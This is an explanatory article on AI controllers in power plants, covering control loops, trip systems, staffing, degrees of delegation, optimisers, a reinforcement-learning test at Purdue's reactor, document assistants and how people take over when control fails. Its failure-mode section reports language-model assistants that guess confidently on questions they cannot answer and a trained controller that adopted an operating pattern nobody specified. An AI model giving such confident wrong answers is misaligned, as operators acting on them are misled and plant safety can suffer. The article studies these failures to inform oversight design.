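# AI control of power plants: staffing, human oversight and what happens when the system fails

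## How a power plant is controlled and who runs it

AI control of power plants is the use of software with a learned model, called an AI controller, to choose or recommend a generating station's operating settings. A learned model derives its behaviour from past data, while ordinary control logic follows rules written by engineers. The power industry adopted automation early. *Synchronization system for a combined cycle electric power plant* (Barrett and Kiscaden, 1978), a Westinghouse patent, describes a plant whose digital computer generated setpoints, or target values, for the gas turbine.

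People still run power plants, though probably fewer people each year. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Power Plant Operators, Distributors, and Dispatchers*, the United States had 29,800 power plant operators in 2025, plus 5,200 nuclear reactor operators. The bureau projects 28,300 plant operators in 2035, partly because modernised control rooms automate some of their tasks. The projection does not separate AI from other kinds of automation.

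### The machine

A combined-cycle gas plant makes electricity twice from the same fuel. A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and spins a generator. Its hot exhaust then passes through a heat recovery steam generator, where it boils water in tubes, and the steam drives a second turbine. The plant in *Neural Network-enabled Domain-consistent Robust Optimisation for Global CO$_2$ Reduction Potential* (2025) has two gas turbines of 395 MW each and a steam turbine system of 388 MW, so about a third of its capacity runs on heat that would be wasted if the gas turbines ran alone. Because the steam system depends on this exhaust, any change an operator makes to a gas turbine affects the steam side a little later.

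### From the valve to the grid

Sensors and actuators form the bottom level of the control system. Sensors measure quantities such as the pressure and temperature of air leaving the compressor, the flow of fuel and the temperature of the steam. Actuators are the valves, motors and switches that change those quantities.

A control loop joins the two. NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the pattern in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems: a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, the controller compares it with a setpoint, and an actuator moves accordingly. Fanoodi, Abdollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Temperature Control of HRSG Superheaters*, give a real case from the Pareh-Sar combined-cycle plant in northern Iran. Steam there should reach the turbine at about 515 °C. Hotter steam wears out the metal, and cooler steam yields less power. A valve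 upstream sprays water into the steam to cool it, and the loop adjusts the spray by a rule of this form:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

*u* is the spray flow the controller commands, and *e* is the error, the measured temperature minus the setpoint. The first term is proportional to the current error. The second, the integral term, adds up past error, so the spray keeps increasing for as long as the steam stays too hot. With an illustrative $K_p$ of 0.2 kg/s per degree, steam 5 °C too hot immediately gets an extra 1 kg/s of water, and the integral term then adds whatever more is needed to return the steam to the setpoint. At most plants, engineers fix the gains, $K_p$ and $K_i$, when they tune the loop.

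Control loops can also be nested. At Pareh-Sar, one controller monitors the steam temperature and sets the target, or setpoint, for a second, faster controller that regulates the water. An AI controller can be added above such loops and change only the upper setpoints, while the older loops continue to move the valves.

More than one control loop can act on a gas turbine's fuel supply. *Dynamic Modelling of Combined Cycle Power Plant for Load Frequency Control* (2021) uses a standard turbine model in which a speed controller and an exhaust-temperature controller each produce a fuel signal, and a selector passes on the lowest signal it receives. Once the exhaust reaches its temperature limit, a request for more power has no effect, whether it comes from a person or from software.

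The conventional control system coordinates the loops. In a power station, it is usually a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to local controllers around the plant and collects their data. NIST notes that distributing control this way limits the damage from a single fault. Operators monitor the process on screens, where they can change setpoints, switch a loop to manual control and read alarms.

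A separate protection system compares measured values with fixed limits and trips the unit if one crosses its limit. GlobalSpec's *Power Generation Handbook* lists what can trip a steam turbine, including overspeed, loss of lubricating oil, poor condenser vacuum and excessive vibration. The trip shuts the steam valves and disconnects the generator. Overspeed can wreck the machine and injure people nearby, so turbines normally have two separate ways to detect it. An engineer in the forum thread *Can you explain me about protective speed and control speed* explains that each must be able to trip the machine by itself, and that the protective one usually has its own speed sensors.

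The safety layer depends on being separate from the control layers above it, so that a bad setpoint from them cannot disable the trip. Some newer designs reduce this separation. NIST describes integrated products that combine control and safety functions, sometimes in one device from one vendor. Anyone adding an AI controller to a plant that uses such products has to check which systems the software can access.

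The control-room operator supervises the equipment and takes direction from a grid dispatcher, who coordinates many plants so that supply matches demand from second to second. PJM (2025), which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, sends each unit an output setpoint every ten seconds and finer regulation signals every two seconds. It expects plants to follow their setpoints automatically unless they have registered as unable to.

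Turbines also respond to the grid without any instruction. When demand exceeds supply, the grid's frequency falls, and a device called a governor opens the fuel or steam valves. PJM asks most large non-nuclear plants for a "droop" of no more than 5 percent. At a 5 percent droop, a 5 percent fall in frequency, or 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, would call up the unit's full rated output. A fall of 0.1 Hz would therefore draw about 13 MW more from a 395 MW turbine that has spare capacity, ignoring the small frequency band in which governors do not react.

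### What operators do

Control-room operators work rotating shifts of 8 or 12 hours. On a quiet shift they watch the screens, answer alarms, adjust output and keep the log. Field operators, often called auxiliary operators in the industry, walk the plant. Their tasks, according to O*NET OnLine's *Power Plant Operators*, a US government list, include looking after pumps, fans, compressors and condensers, taking oil and water samples, and tightening leaking joints. EBSCO's *Power Plant Operator* describes plants where junior operators do much of the checking and lubrication, a senior operator is responsible for safety, and everyone takes part in emergency drills. Field operators can also notice things the instruments don't measure, such as the sound of a bearing or a puddle beside a pump.

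Start-up is busier than steady operation. Operators or automatic sequences bring auxiliary systems into service in order, light the gas turbine, and match the generator's voltage, frequency and phase to the grid before connecting it. Steam pipes and turbine casings have to warm slowly, because thick metal cracks if one side heats much faster than the other. Many plants have automated part of this, but operators still need to know when to intervene. Combined Cycle Journal's *PERFORMANCE IMPROVEMENT* recommends turning the written procedures into live sequences on the control system, with buttons that let the operator hold, abort, override or switch to manual.

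During a fault, the operator's work changes again, from following a procedure to finding out what is wrong. On 1 May 2023, staff at Pareh-Sar raised the gas turbine's load by about 25 MW with the old fixed-gain spray loop in service. The steam reached 523 °C, roughly 6 °C above target and close to the temperature at which the boiler trips. An alarm sounded and the operator lowered the temperature setpoint. The plant's records also showed that the spray valve was leaking, because water kept flowing when the control system had commanded no flow. An operator who looked only at the command would have thought the valve was shut. Comparing the command with the measured flow revealed the leak, but someone still had to remove the nozzle to find the cracks in it.

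### Other kinds of plant

Nuclear plants have the same layers but stricter rules. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it needs cooling long after a shutdown. US reactor operators need a federal licence, which they cannot transfer from one plant to another.

Hydroelectric plants burn no fuel and can start within minutes, but their operators also control a river, and a sudden release of water can endanger people downstream. Wind and solar plants consist of many small units spread over a wide area, each with its own controller. They suit the arrangement NIST describes for dispersed equipment, in which a distant control centre polls field devices at set intervals (5 or 60 seconds in its example) and sends new setpoints when needed. Staff visit mainly to inspect and repair. Such plants have run for years without a permanent on-site crew, so they are a poor guide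 to the staffing a large steam plant needs.

### How much a plant can delegate

An AI controller can have one of three degrees of authority over a setting. The right-hand column gives the matching term from the wider literature on automation.

| Degree of delegation | Who changes the setting | What people do | Usual term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory mode | A person, on the AI's recommendation | Accept or reject each change | Human in the loop |
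| Closed-loop mode | The AI controller, within limits | Supervise, and override if necessary | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous operation | The AI controller, for long periods | Respond when called; nobody directs or watches continuously | Human out of the loop |

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, draw the important distinction between the first two rows. A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop can only interrupt or reverse it. If the person is distracted, the setting stays unchanged in advisory mode, but the change goes ahead in closed-loop mode.

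They add a fourth arrangement, human in command, in which people set the goals, safety limits and conditions for escalation, and the AI works within them. A plant can combine this with any row of the table. They also expect one installation to use several modes at once, which fits power plants well. The trip system has always acted without waiting for human approval, and nobody would want that to change. An owner might let an AI controller tune combustion in closed-loop mode but keep it advisory during start-up. "The plant runs on AI" is therefore too coarse a description to judge without knowing which settings the AI controls, within what limits, and who can take back control.

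"Closed loop" has two meanings here. Control engineers use it for any loop in which the measured result feeds back into the next action, like the spray valve above. A plant whose AI only gives advice still has many closed loops in this older sense. In the table, "closed-loop mode" means more narrowly that the AI controller itself changes settings.

### Two things called outsourcing

"Outsourcing" a plant's operation can mean letting software make decisions or having another firm run the plant, and a company can do either without the other.

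It has long been common for one company to own a power plant and another to run it. US reliability rules treat Generator Owner and Generator Operator as distinct roles. FERC, the federal energy regulator, approved a change to both definitions, proposed in a 2025 filing, to cover more wind, solar and similar plants. Contracts divide the work further. One template in Law Insider's *Generator Responsibilities Clause Samples* lets an owner authorise another party to direct its generating units by relaying instructions from PJM, a grid operator, including in emergencies. PJM also has a form that owners can use to appoint an outside company to deal with it.

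A plant's owner can use AI control, hire a contractor to run the plant, do both or do neither. For example, an owner can license an AI controller and keep its own crew in the control room, or a contractor can run a plant with experienced people on site and no AI. The hardest questions arise when an outside firm supervises several plants from a remote operations centre and AI controllers make the routine changes. The owner may then employ nobody who has recently run the plant, and may depend on one company for both the software and the people who would take over from it.

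PJM's manual requires generators to have staff whom PJM can reach at any hour. Under the manual, the control centres that deal with PJM should also be staffed around the clock by people trained for normal and emergency conditions. The manual does not settle how many people must be on site, and because one control centre can serve many units, a company could meet both provisions with nobody at the plant.

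### Stopping safely and staying on line

The leaking valve at Pareh-Sar had two different outcomes. In 2022 the leak went undetected, the steam overheated badly, and the plant went through emergency shutdowns that Fanoodi and colleagues describe as expensive. In 2023 an operator saw the temperature rising, lowered the setpoint and kept the unit running at reduced output. Shutting a plant down and keeping it running are different tasks, and people who argue about how to staff AI-controlled plants often make the mistake of treating them as one.

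Engineers can set up most of a safe shutdown in advance. The limits are fixed, the trip is automatic, and the end state is known: fuel and steam shut off, generator disconnected, and oil still reaching the bearings while the shaft slows down. People have to notice when a needed trip has not happened, start it by hand, and confirm that everything closed. A small crew with good drills can do that at a gas plant, but a nuclear plant needs a good deal more because the reactor must still be cooled after it shuts down.

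When a plant keeps generating through a fault, there is no single end state to aim for, so someone has to work out which reading is wrong, decide how much output the plant can still carry, and hold it there, perhaps for days and across several shifts. NIST recommends that control systems be able to step down from full automation to an emergency mode with operators more involved, and then to manual operation with no automation. Each step down relies more on control-room operators who can run the loops themselves, field operators at the equipment, technicians to repair it, and engineers who understand the control logic. Plant operators typically need several years of on-site training to become fully competent, so a company cannot wait until a fault occurs to hire this group.

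Lowering a setpoint also loses far less power than tripping a turbine. Fanoodi and colleagues estimate that raising the steam setpoint by three or four degrees would gain 1 to 2 MW per steam unit, so lowering it by the same amount should lose about as much. Tripping one gas turbine at the 1,180 MW plant would remove 395 MW and, as a rough illustration, half of the steam turbine's output, for a total of close to 590 MW. That is safe for the plant but may not be for the grid. NIST warns that the loss of a large generating unit can cause an imbalance that spreads into a wide blackout. Even if an owner shows that an AI-controlled plant will always stop safely, the dispatcher still has to replace the lost power.

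## How AI systems make plant decisions

An AI controller does most of its work while the plant is running normally. This kind of software, called a closed-loop optimiser, searches for settings that burn slightly less fuel, emit less pollution or cause less wear on the metal. It repeats the search every few minutes as the weather and power demand change. Other AI systems in the power industry work differently and have less authority. By late 2026, most US nuclear plants had adopted AI that searches documents and advises staff. Researchers had also used a learned controller to adjust a reactor's power, but only at a small reactor on a university campus.

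### One cycle of an optimiser

The optimiser starts each cycle by reading temperatures, pressures, flows and output from the conventional control system. It usually averages these readings over several minutes and discards any that cannot be right. The quality of the instruments limits every later step, because a saving of 1 percent is hard to find in readings that may be off by 5 percent. Before Purdue University converted its research reactor to digital controls, staff could read its power only to within about 5 percent. They can now read it to a fraction of a watt, according to Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026).

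A learned model then predicts what the plant would do at other settings. Engineers train it on months or years of plant records, which pair past settings and outside conditions with the resulting fuel use, emissions and temperatures. An optimiser needs these predictions to choose settings, but some plants use them without one. For example, Blue Wave AI Labs worked with Constellation and Southern Nuclear, two operators of US reactors, to develop a model that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors. These limits restrict how much power the fuel may produce. The International Atomic Energy Agency gave the companies its 2025 innovation award for AI, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

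The optimiser also needs a definition of "better". Engineers supply it as a cost to minimise, together with limits that the answer must respect:

$$\min_{x}\; c_F F(x,d) + c_E E(x,d) + c_W W(x,d)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad P(x,d) = P_{\text{target}},\qquad T(x,d) \le T_{\max} - m,\qquad |x - x_{\text{now}}| \le \Delta$$

*x* is the set of setpoints the optimiser may choose, and *d* is whatever the plant cannot control, such as the air temperature. *F*, *E* and *W* are the predicted fuel use, emissions and wear, and the three *c* terms are prices that convert them to money. Output *P* must match what the grid dispatcher asked for. A temperature *T* must stay below its maximum by at least a margin *m*, because the prediction may be wrong. No setpoint may move by more than Δ in one cycle. Real optimisers have many more limits of the same form.

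The steam at the Pareh-Sar plant, whose target is about 515 °C, makes a convenient example. Raising that target saves gas at a fixed output but adds wear. Let *x* be the number of degrees above 515. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each degree saves $14 an hour in fuel and $2 an hour in emission charges, while wear costs $2x^2$ dollars an hour. The change in hourly cost is then

$$J(x) = -16x + 2x^2$$

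| Steam setpoint | Fuel and emissions saved ($/h) | Extra wear ($/h) | Net saving ($/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 515 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 517 °C | 32 | 8 | 24 |
| 518 °C | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| 519 °C | 64 | 32 | 32 |
| 521 °C | 96 | 72 | 24 |

Without limits, the best setting is 519 °C, where the slope of the cost, $-16 + 4x$, is zero. If the engineers have set a maximum of 521 °C and a margin of 3 °C, the optimiser can go no higher than 518 °C, so the margin costs $2 an hour. If it can also move only 2 °C per cycle, it proposes 517 °C now and 518 °C in the next cycle, provided conditions stay the same.

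Unless the optimiser is only advisory, it sends the 517 °C target straight to the conventional control system, which should check it against its own permitted range and reject or cap any value outside it. The spray loop then brings the steam to the accepted temperature. The protection system's trip limit does not change. The next cycle starts from new measurements, which also show how accurate the last prediction was.

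A closed-loop optimiser can therefore change an agreed list of setpoints without approval, within agreed ranges and step sizes. It should not be able to change the prices, limits or trip settings. The prices deserve more attention than they usually get, especially the price of wear, because no meter measures wear directly. If wear in the example cost twice as much as the engineers assumed, the net saving at 518 °C would be $12 an hour instead of $30, but the fuel bill would be the same.

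### Combustion tuning

Tuning a gas turbine's burners is a similar problem with faster feedback. Modern turbines mix the fuel with plenty of air before burning it, which keeps the flame relatively cool and limits nitrogen oxide formation. But too much air makes the flame unstable. Pressure pulses can then damage the combustor, and the flame may go out and trip the unit. The range of mixtures that avoids both high emissions and an unstable flame shifts with air temperature and gas composition, so a setting that a technician chose in July may be poor in January.

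An automatic tuner shifts fuel between groups of nozzles while it monitors emissions and pressure pulses. Suppose the exhaust contains 8 parts per million of nitrogen oxides against a permitted 9, and the pulses are growing. The tuner sends 1 percent more of the fuel to the pilot nozzles, which steady the flame. The pulses shrink, but emissions rise to 8.5, so the tuner has little room to repeat the move.

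In closed-loop mode, an automatic combustion tuner on a gas turbine can typically change the fuel split within a narrow band without operator approval. The speed and exhaust-temperature controllers still set the total amount of fuel. Some tuners use a learned model of the combustor. Others follow fixed rules and are ordinary control logic, even if they are marketed as AI. A buyer needs to find out which type a tuner is, because the two need different tests.

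### Reinforcement learning and the Purdue reactor

An optimiser solves a fresh problem in every cycle. A reinforcement-learning controller does most of its searching beforehand. During training it tries many actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. The result is a policy, a function that turns measurements directly into actions. For holding a reactor at a target power $P^*$, a simple reward would be

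$$r = -(P - P^*)^2 - \lambda(\Delta u)^2$$

where Δ*u* is how far the control rod moved. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving the rod too much. A small λ gives a controller that tracks the target closely and works the rod hard. A large λ gives a sluggish one.

*Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2025) lists drawbacks of reinforcement learning for nuclear plants. Training takes many trials, the outcome depends heavily on how engineers write the reward, and a policy trained for one reactor design may not transfer to another. Engineers can't let a controller learn from its mistakes on a working power reactor, so the quality of the simulator matters a great deal.

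In 2026 a team from Idaho National Laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue tried the method on a real reactor (Patel, 2026, *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*). Only part of the test used AI. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026), the team first adjusted the power remotely with a digital control loop, then made that loop more autonomous with a reinforcement-learning model running in simulation software.

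Computers in Idaho worked with a cloud service in Virginia and a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with live data from the reactor. Together they calculated how an auxiliary control rod in Indiana should move. The system smoothed out small fluctuations and held the power steady without anyone at the reactor moving the rod by hand. The reactor's separate safety systems kept full control throughout and could overrule the remote system, which controlled only that one rod.

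That is a real advance on simulation, but a commercial plant is still a large step away. Purdue University says its reactor produces about as much power as ten microwave ovens use, or roughly 10 kW. A 395 MW gas turbine produces around 40,000 times as much. The laboratory did not say how much smaller the fluctuations became, and it reported no trial with a failed sensor or a broken link between the sites. Most commercial reactors also lack the equipment to repeat the test. Purdue's is the only fully digital reactor that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed, and at other US reactors digital technology is mostly limited to the sensors. A power company would have to replace much of a reactor's control system before a learned controller could operate any of its equipment.

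Stylianos Chatzidakis, the reactor's associate director, sees remote control as a way to cut costs by running several small reactors from one distant control room. In a March 2026 project presentation, Chatzidakis (2026) said the goal was to validate "semi-autonomous control" by experiment, which seems a fair description of the field today.

### Reactor controllers in simulation

Other learned controllers have run only in simulators. Lee and colleagues addressed a problem for any system trained on examples of good control, which is that several different rod movements can bring a reactor to the same power. Suppose that inserting either of two groups of rods by ten steps would reach the target power. A model trained to stay close to both examples might insert each group by five steps, which might miss the target. The team therefore judged each command by its result in a simulator.

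Researchers trained a small language model, with 360 million parameters, to write control rod commands as text. It first learned the form of valid commands, then which commands went with which changes in power. The researchers tested it in 2,000 simulated runs for each size of training set. With 1,000 training scenarios, 6 percent of the runs ended within 1 percent of the target power. With 100,000 scenarios, 92 percent did, and none missed by more than 10 percent. A version adapted to a second, simpler simulator succeeded in more than 94 percent of runs.

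The training data contained four kinds of rod movement in balanced amounts, yet the largest model moved a single group of rods in 95 percent of its runs. Lee and colleagues regard this as a good sign because moving one group is more robust than coordinating two. They may be right, but training still produced an operating pattern that nobody had specified, and engineers found it only by counting the model's actions.

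With a 92 percent success rate, about 160 of the 2,000 runs missed the 1 percent band. Many of those misses would probably be harmless. A bigger limitation is that each run was a single manoeuvre under normal conditions. Lee and colleagues state that their results do not yet cover abnormal operation, sensor faults or uncertainty in the model's answers. They propose the system, which has no control over a real plant, as one component among other safeguards.

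*Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a far more ambitious plan in Shanghai in July, for a five-layer AI system that would control reactors and cover every stage from design to decommissioning. This is a research programme and is little evidence of what Chinese operators use today. South Korea's part in the work described here is also in research, through Lee, who is affiliated with both Hanyang University and Illinois.

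### Assistants that search and advise

By contrast, the AI that nuclear plants have adopted in large numbers helps workers search documents. Atomic Canyon, a Californian company, developed the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with industry bodies and launched it across the US nuclear fleet in August 2026. A worker asks a question in plain language, and a retrieval model trained on more than 53 million pages of Nuclear Regulatory Commission data finds relevant passages by meaning as well as by keyword. The worker can then ask questions about the results. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two versions, one for regulations, standards and technical reports, and the other for past events at plants.

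*IEEE Spectrum* reported in October that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had received an offer to integrate AI into their operations during the year, and that most had accepted. But the same article, which Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes at length, adds that NIVA and its competitor Nuclearn "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Neither tool may change plant settings, even with approval. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions at nuclear plants in the short or long term, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the article.

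The evidence that plants have these assistants is stronger than the evidence of what the assistants achieve. Plants piloted NIVA for six months, including those of Constellation, which runs 21 reactors. Constellation said publicly that it is "exploring" how such tools can help employees find and apply expertise. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation for the research institute EPRI, carries a warning that every screenshot shows unverified output. The warning is sensible because an assistant with no control over equipment can still affect it if an operator acts on a wrong answer about a procedure.

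Developers are also building assistants that help diagnose equipment faults. Atomic Canyon planned to pilot a troubleshooting version of its assistant before the end of 2026, which Nuclear Engineering International describes as a step from finding documents to diagnosing physical faults alongside plant engineers. Argonne National Laboratory has tested a diagnostic system with a language model that answers operators' questions about sensor readings. Enlit's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that the system identified a faulty sensor and explained the problem at a test facility for parts of sodium-cooled reactors. The engineers took this as a sign that the tool can be trusted in complex systems, but one faulty sensor at a test facility is weak evidence for that.

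Nuclearn, an AI supplier, says it has more than 65 US partners. GPS Daily's *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* credits the company's model with using 20 years of records to resolve a long-standing pump problem at a Texas plant in under four hours. It also reports that the company aims to cut operating and maintenance costs by 30 to 50 percent. The pump case is only an anecdote, and the cost reduction is a target rather than a result. In *Working smarter in nuclear*, Nuclearn co-founder Brad Fox told Appleyard that the excess cost lies in documentation and compliance, not safety or operations. Reaching the target would therefore show that AI can cut paperwork, which is useful but would be little evidence that AI can run the plant.

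### Gas processing, and what counts as a gain

Oil and gas companies have gone further than most in planning for sites without people. Aker BP is building three platforms for its Yggdrasil field, more than 150 km off the Norwegian coast, and will run them from a control room in Stavanger. Two will normally have nobody on board. The company eventually wants start-up to take one button press. This is difficult because pumps, compressors and subsurface drives have to start in a precise order while the pressure at the wells changes from day to day. A single mistake can result in up to a week of lost production.

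For now, the planned AI is mostly an adviser. It will flag unusual readings, rank jobs and draft shift plans, and people will act on its output. In *No Boots on Deck?*, Koch calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision and writes that operators must keep final authority. This caution is fairly credible because Koch is a vice president at Siemens Energy, which supplies the platforms' control systems. The benefits the article lists, such as faster start-ups and less unplanned downtime, are less credible because it gives no figures for them. Yggdrasil will have no operating results until production begins, which is expected in 2027.

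The useful measure of an optimiser at a fossil-fuel plant is the change in heat rate, the fuel energy the plant uses per unit of electricity. For example, if a gas plant uses 7,000 kJ per kilowatt-hour, a 1 percent improvement saves 70 kJ per kilowatt-hour. Ordinary variation can easily hide a change of that size or be mistaken for one. Gas turbines run more efficiently in cold air and after a compressor wash, so an owner who switches on an optimiser in summer and compares fuel use in winter will attribute the effect of the colder air to the software.

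A fairer trial would switch the optimiser on and off on alternate days, compare periods of equal output, and correct for air temperature. It would also count the hours when operators turned the optimiser off. Suppose the software saves 1 percent while it is running, but operators trust it enough to run it only 60 percent of the time. The plant then saves about 0.6 percent, and a supplier that quotes only the 1 percent leaves out both the lower saving and the operators' doubts, which the buyer needs to know about.

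### From approving to supervising

Advisory mode is usually the cautious choice at first, but it can require more approvals than any operator can consider seriously. For illustration, an optimiser that proposes six new setpoints every ten minutes would need 36 approvals an hour, or 432 in a 12-hour shift. Software companies have met the same problem with AI-written code. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that AI produces work faster than people can review it.

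Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, including a design owner at a renewable energy provider and a consultant on underwater vehicles for the energy sector. They studied generative AI in software, so the findings apply to plant control only by analogy. The consultant said a customer wanted autonomous operation at the press of a button, and described a project that had to be broken into 250 parts, each of which engineers could test. A power company could similarly hand over authority to an AI system one setpoint or start-up step at a time.

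The study also argues that more autonomy is not always progress. It proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the authority an organisation gives to AI should match the organisation's ability to check, contain and trace what the AI does, because too much authority creates danger and too little creates pointless work. If this holds for power plants, an owner could sensibly leave combustion tuning in closed-loop mode permanently but only ever let the AI advise on start-up.

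Once operators stop approving individual changes, they need something else to check. Yavuz Arik, an energy consultant quoted in Nuclear News' *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025), says people should make sure the data and calculations are accurate, and considers AI useful once they are. Koch adds that operators must be able to trace and verify every decision. He says software that gives a slightly different answer each time may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant.

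How well an operator can check a recommendation depends largely on what the screen shows. In the steam example, an operator who sees only "518 °C" can do little except accept it. The operator can compare the recommendation with what is happening at the plant if the screen also shows that the cheapest setting was 519 °C, that the temperature limit held it to 518 °C, and that the expected saving is $30 an hour.

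## How AI control fails and how much time people have

An operator can check an AI controller's recommendation against the plant's actual condition only if the readings on the screen are right. A false reading can mislead both the operator and the AI. In that case, whether people can still take over depends on how soon they notice the problem and how long the plant can safely go without intervention.

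### What the operator sees

The mildest failure is usually that the AI stops. When its server crashes or its network link drops, the screen shows that it is offline, and the conventional control system holds the last setpoints or returns to defaults. The plant keeps running, but the old setpoints, such as a gas turbine's fuel split, gradually become unsuitable as conditions change.

An AI controller can also act wrongly and set off an alarm, for example by raising the steam temperature past an alarm limit. The operator then knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the AI, a sensor or a valve.

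The most dangerous failure is one in which the AI takes a wrong action and no alarm sounds. Every reading looks normal, either because a reading is false or because no instrument measures the harm, as with slow wear on hot metal. As a result, nobody starts to respond in the time available.

Extra monitoring can raise an alarm for some failures that would otherwise be silent. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, suggest tracking how often an AI system hits its limits and how close it comes to unsafe conditions. If a signal crosses its threshold, the AI loses some of its freedom to act. If the problem persists, the system returns to a more cautious policy, and eventually a person has to approve each action. A low threshold catches more faults but also produces more false alarms for people to review. The paper proposes a design framework for generative AI and does not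 test it on a power plant. The monitor would also miss a fault if it relied on the same false sensor readings as the controller.

### How a controller comes to act wrongly

A faulty sensor can let the steam exceed its temperature limit while the screen looks normal. In the earlier steam example, the engineers allowed at most 521 °C and the optimiser stopped 3 °C below that, at 518 °C. Suppose the temperature sensor reads 4 °C low. The spray loop cuts the cooling water until the sensor reads 518 °C, when the steam is actually at 522 °C. The screen shows the temperature the AI predicted. With a second sensor, operators could see that the readings disagreed, but not which one was right. With three, the system can reject one bad reading that disagrees with the other two, unless all three sensors share a mounting or calibration mistake.

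**Conditions outside the training data.** A learned model returns a number for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data. If that data stops at an air temperature of 38 °C and a heatwave brings 44 °C, the model extends the curve it fitted to milder days. The result may be good or badly wrong, and nothing in the number shows which. The optimiser tends to make the error worse because it picks the setting with the lowest predicted cost, and so tends to select settings whose cost the model underestimates.

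Engineers can block optimisation when a measurement falls outside the range in the model's training data. Unfamiliar combinations of measurements are harder to catch because each measurement may be within its usual range. Dai and colleagues argue that standard training for generative AI favours typical cases and smooths out rare ones, such as a surge in demand while sensors are degrading. Mistakes are also most harmful in these rare cases.

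A fixed model's predictions slowly become less accurate as equipment ages. Compressor blades get dirty and scale builds up in boiler tubes, so the same setting no longer has the predicted effect. If the error in predicted steam temperature grew by an illustrative 0.1 °C a week, no single cycle would look odd, but after 30 weeks the error would have used up the 3 °C margin. Retraining on recent records normally fixes this. If a sensor has drifted over the same months, though, retraining builds its false readings into the new model.

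A software update can introduce a fault. The new version might use different units for pressure, or contain a limit copied from another plant. It can start up normally and fail only in conditions that the tests didn't cover. The operator's experience with the old version is then a poor guide, even if the screen looks the same. If a supplier sends the same update to all its customers, one mistake can affect many plants at once.

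**Confident wrong advice** comes mainly from language models, which plants use as assistants. A model that can't answer a question correctly may guess instead of declining, and the guess can read just like a correct answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess on questions they fail to answer correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

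These percentages apply only to the questions an assistant doesn't answer correctly. Suppose two assistants each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If one guesses on 59 percent of the remaining 100, it gives 59 wrong answers, or about one in every 16 answers it offers. If the other guesses on 4 percent, it gives four wrong answers, or one in 226. An operator would have to treat the two quite differently, even though both get the same number right. The test covers general facts rather than plant procedures, and an assistant that searches a plant's own documents may guess less.

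A numerical optimiser has a cruder version of the same fault. It produces a setpoint in every cycle unless engineers have added a check that can block the output.

### The takeover condition

A person can take over successfully only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{travel}} + t_{\text{act}} < T_{\text{available}}$$

The time available, $T_{\text{available}}$, runs from the start of the fault until it is too late to act. The last term on the left includes checking that the action worked.

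The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a similar comparison to judge whether staff could protect a reactor by hand after a fire. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) measures time from a little later, when operators receive a cue that they need to act. That suits a fire, which normally sets off an alarm. It would make an AI controller that fails silently look safer than it is, because the time before somebody noticed the failure would not count.

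The guide also distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in time, even if only one attempt in three succeeds. It is reliable if different crews can repeat it in time, under varying conditions, with a high success rate. A total time that barely fits into the time available therefore doesn't show that an action is reliable.

An AI controller might adjust a boiler's feedwater valve so often that the valve wears and jams partly shut. In this example, an alarm sounds at once, and the boiler will trip on low water in 15 minutes (an illustrative figure) unless someone opens a bypass valve by hand.

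In the other case, a temperature sensor on a transformer reads low, so an AI controller slows the cooling fans to save power. No alarm sounds at first, and the transformer will overheat in six hours. Field operators pass a separate gauge on the transformer every two hours, so on average they discover the fault after one hour. If nobody is on site, the first sign is an alarm from a different sensor after three hours. The switch that overrides the fans is at the transformer.

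| Minutes | Jammed valve, crew on site | Jammed valve, site unstaffed | Slow fans, crew on site | Slow fans, site unstaffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 | 1 | 60 | 180 |
| Diagnose | 4 | 6 | 20 | 45 |
| Decide | 1 | 1 | 10 | 15 |
| Travel | 3 | 60 | 5 | 60 |
| Act and check | 3 | 3 | 40 | 40 |
| **Total** | **12** | **71** | **135** | **340** |
| Time available | 15 | 15 | 360 | 360 |
| Result | 3 to spare | 56 too late | 225 to spare | 20 to spare |

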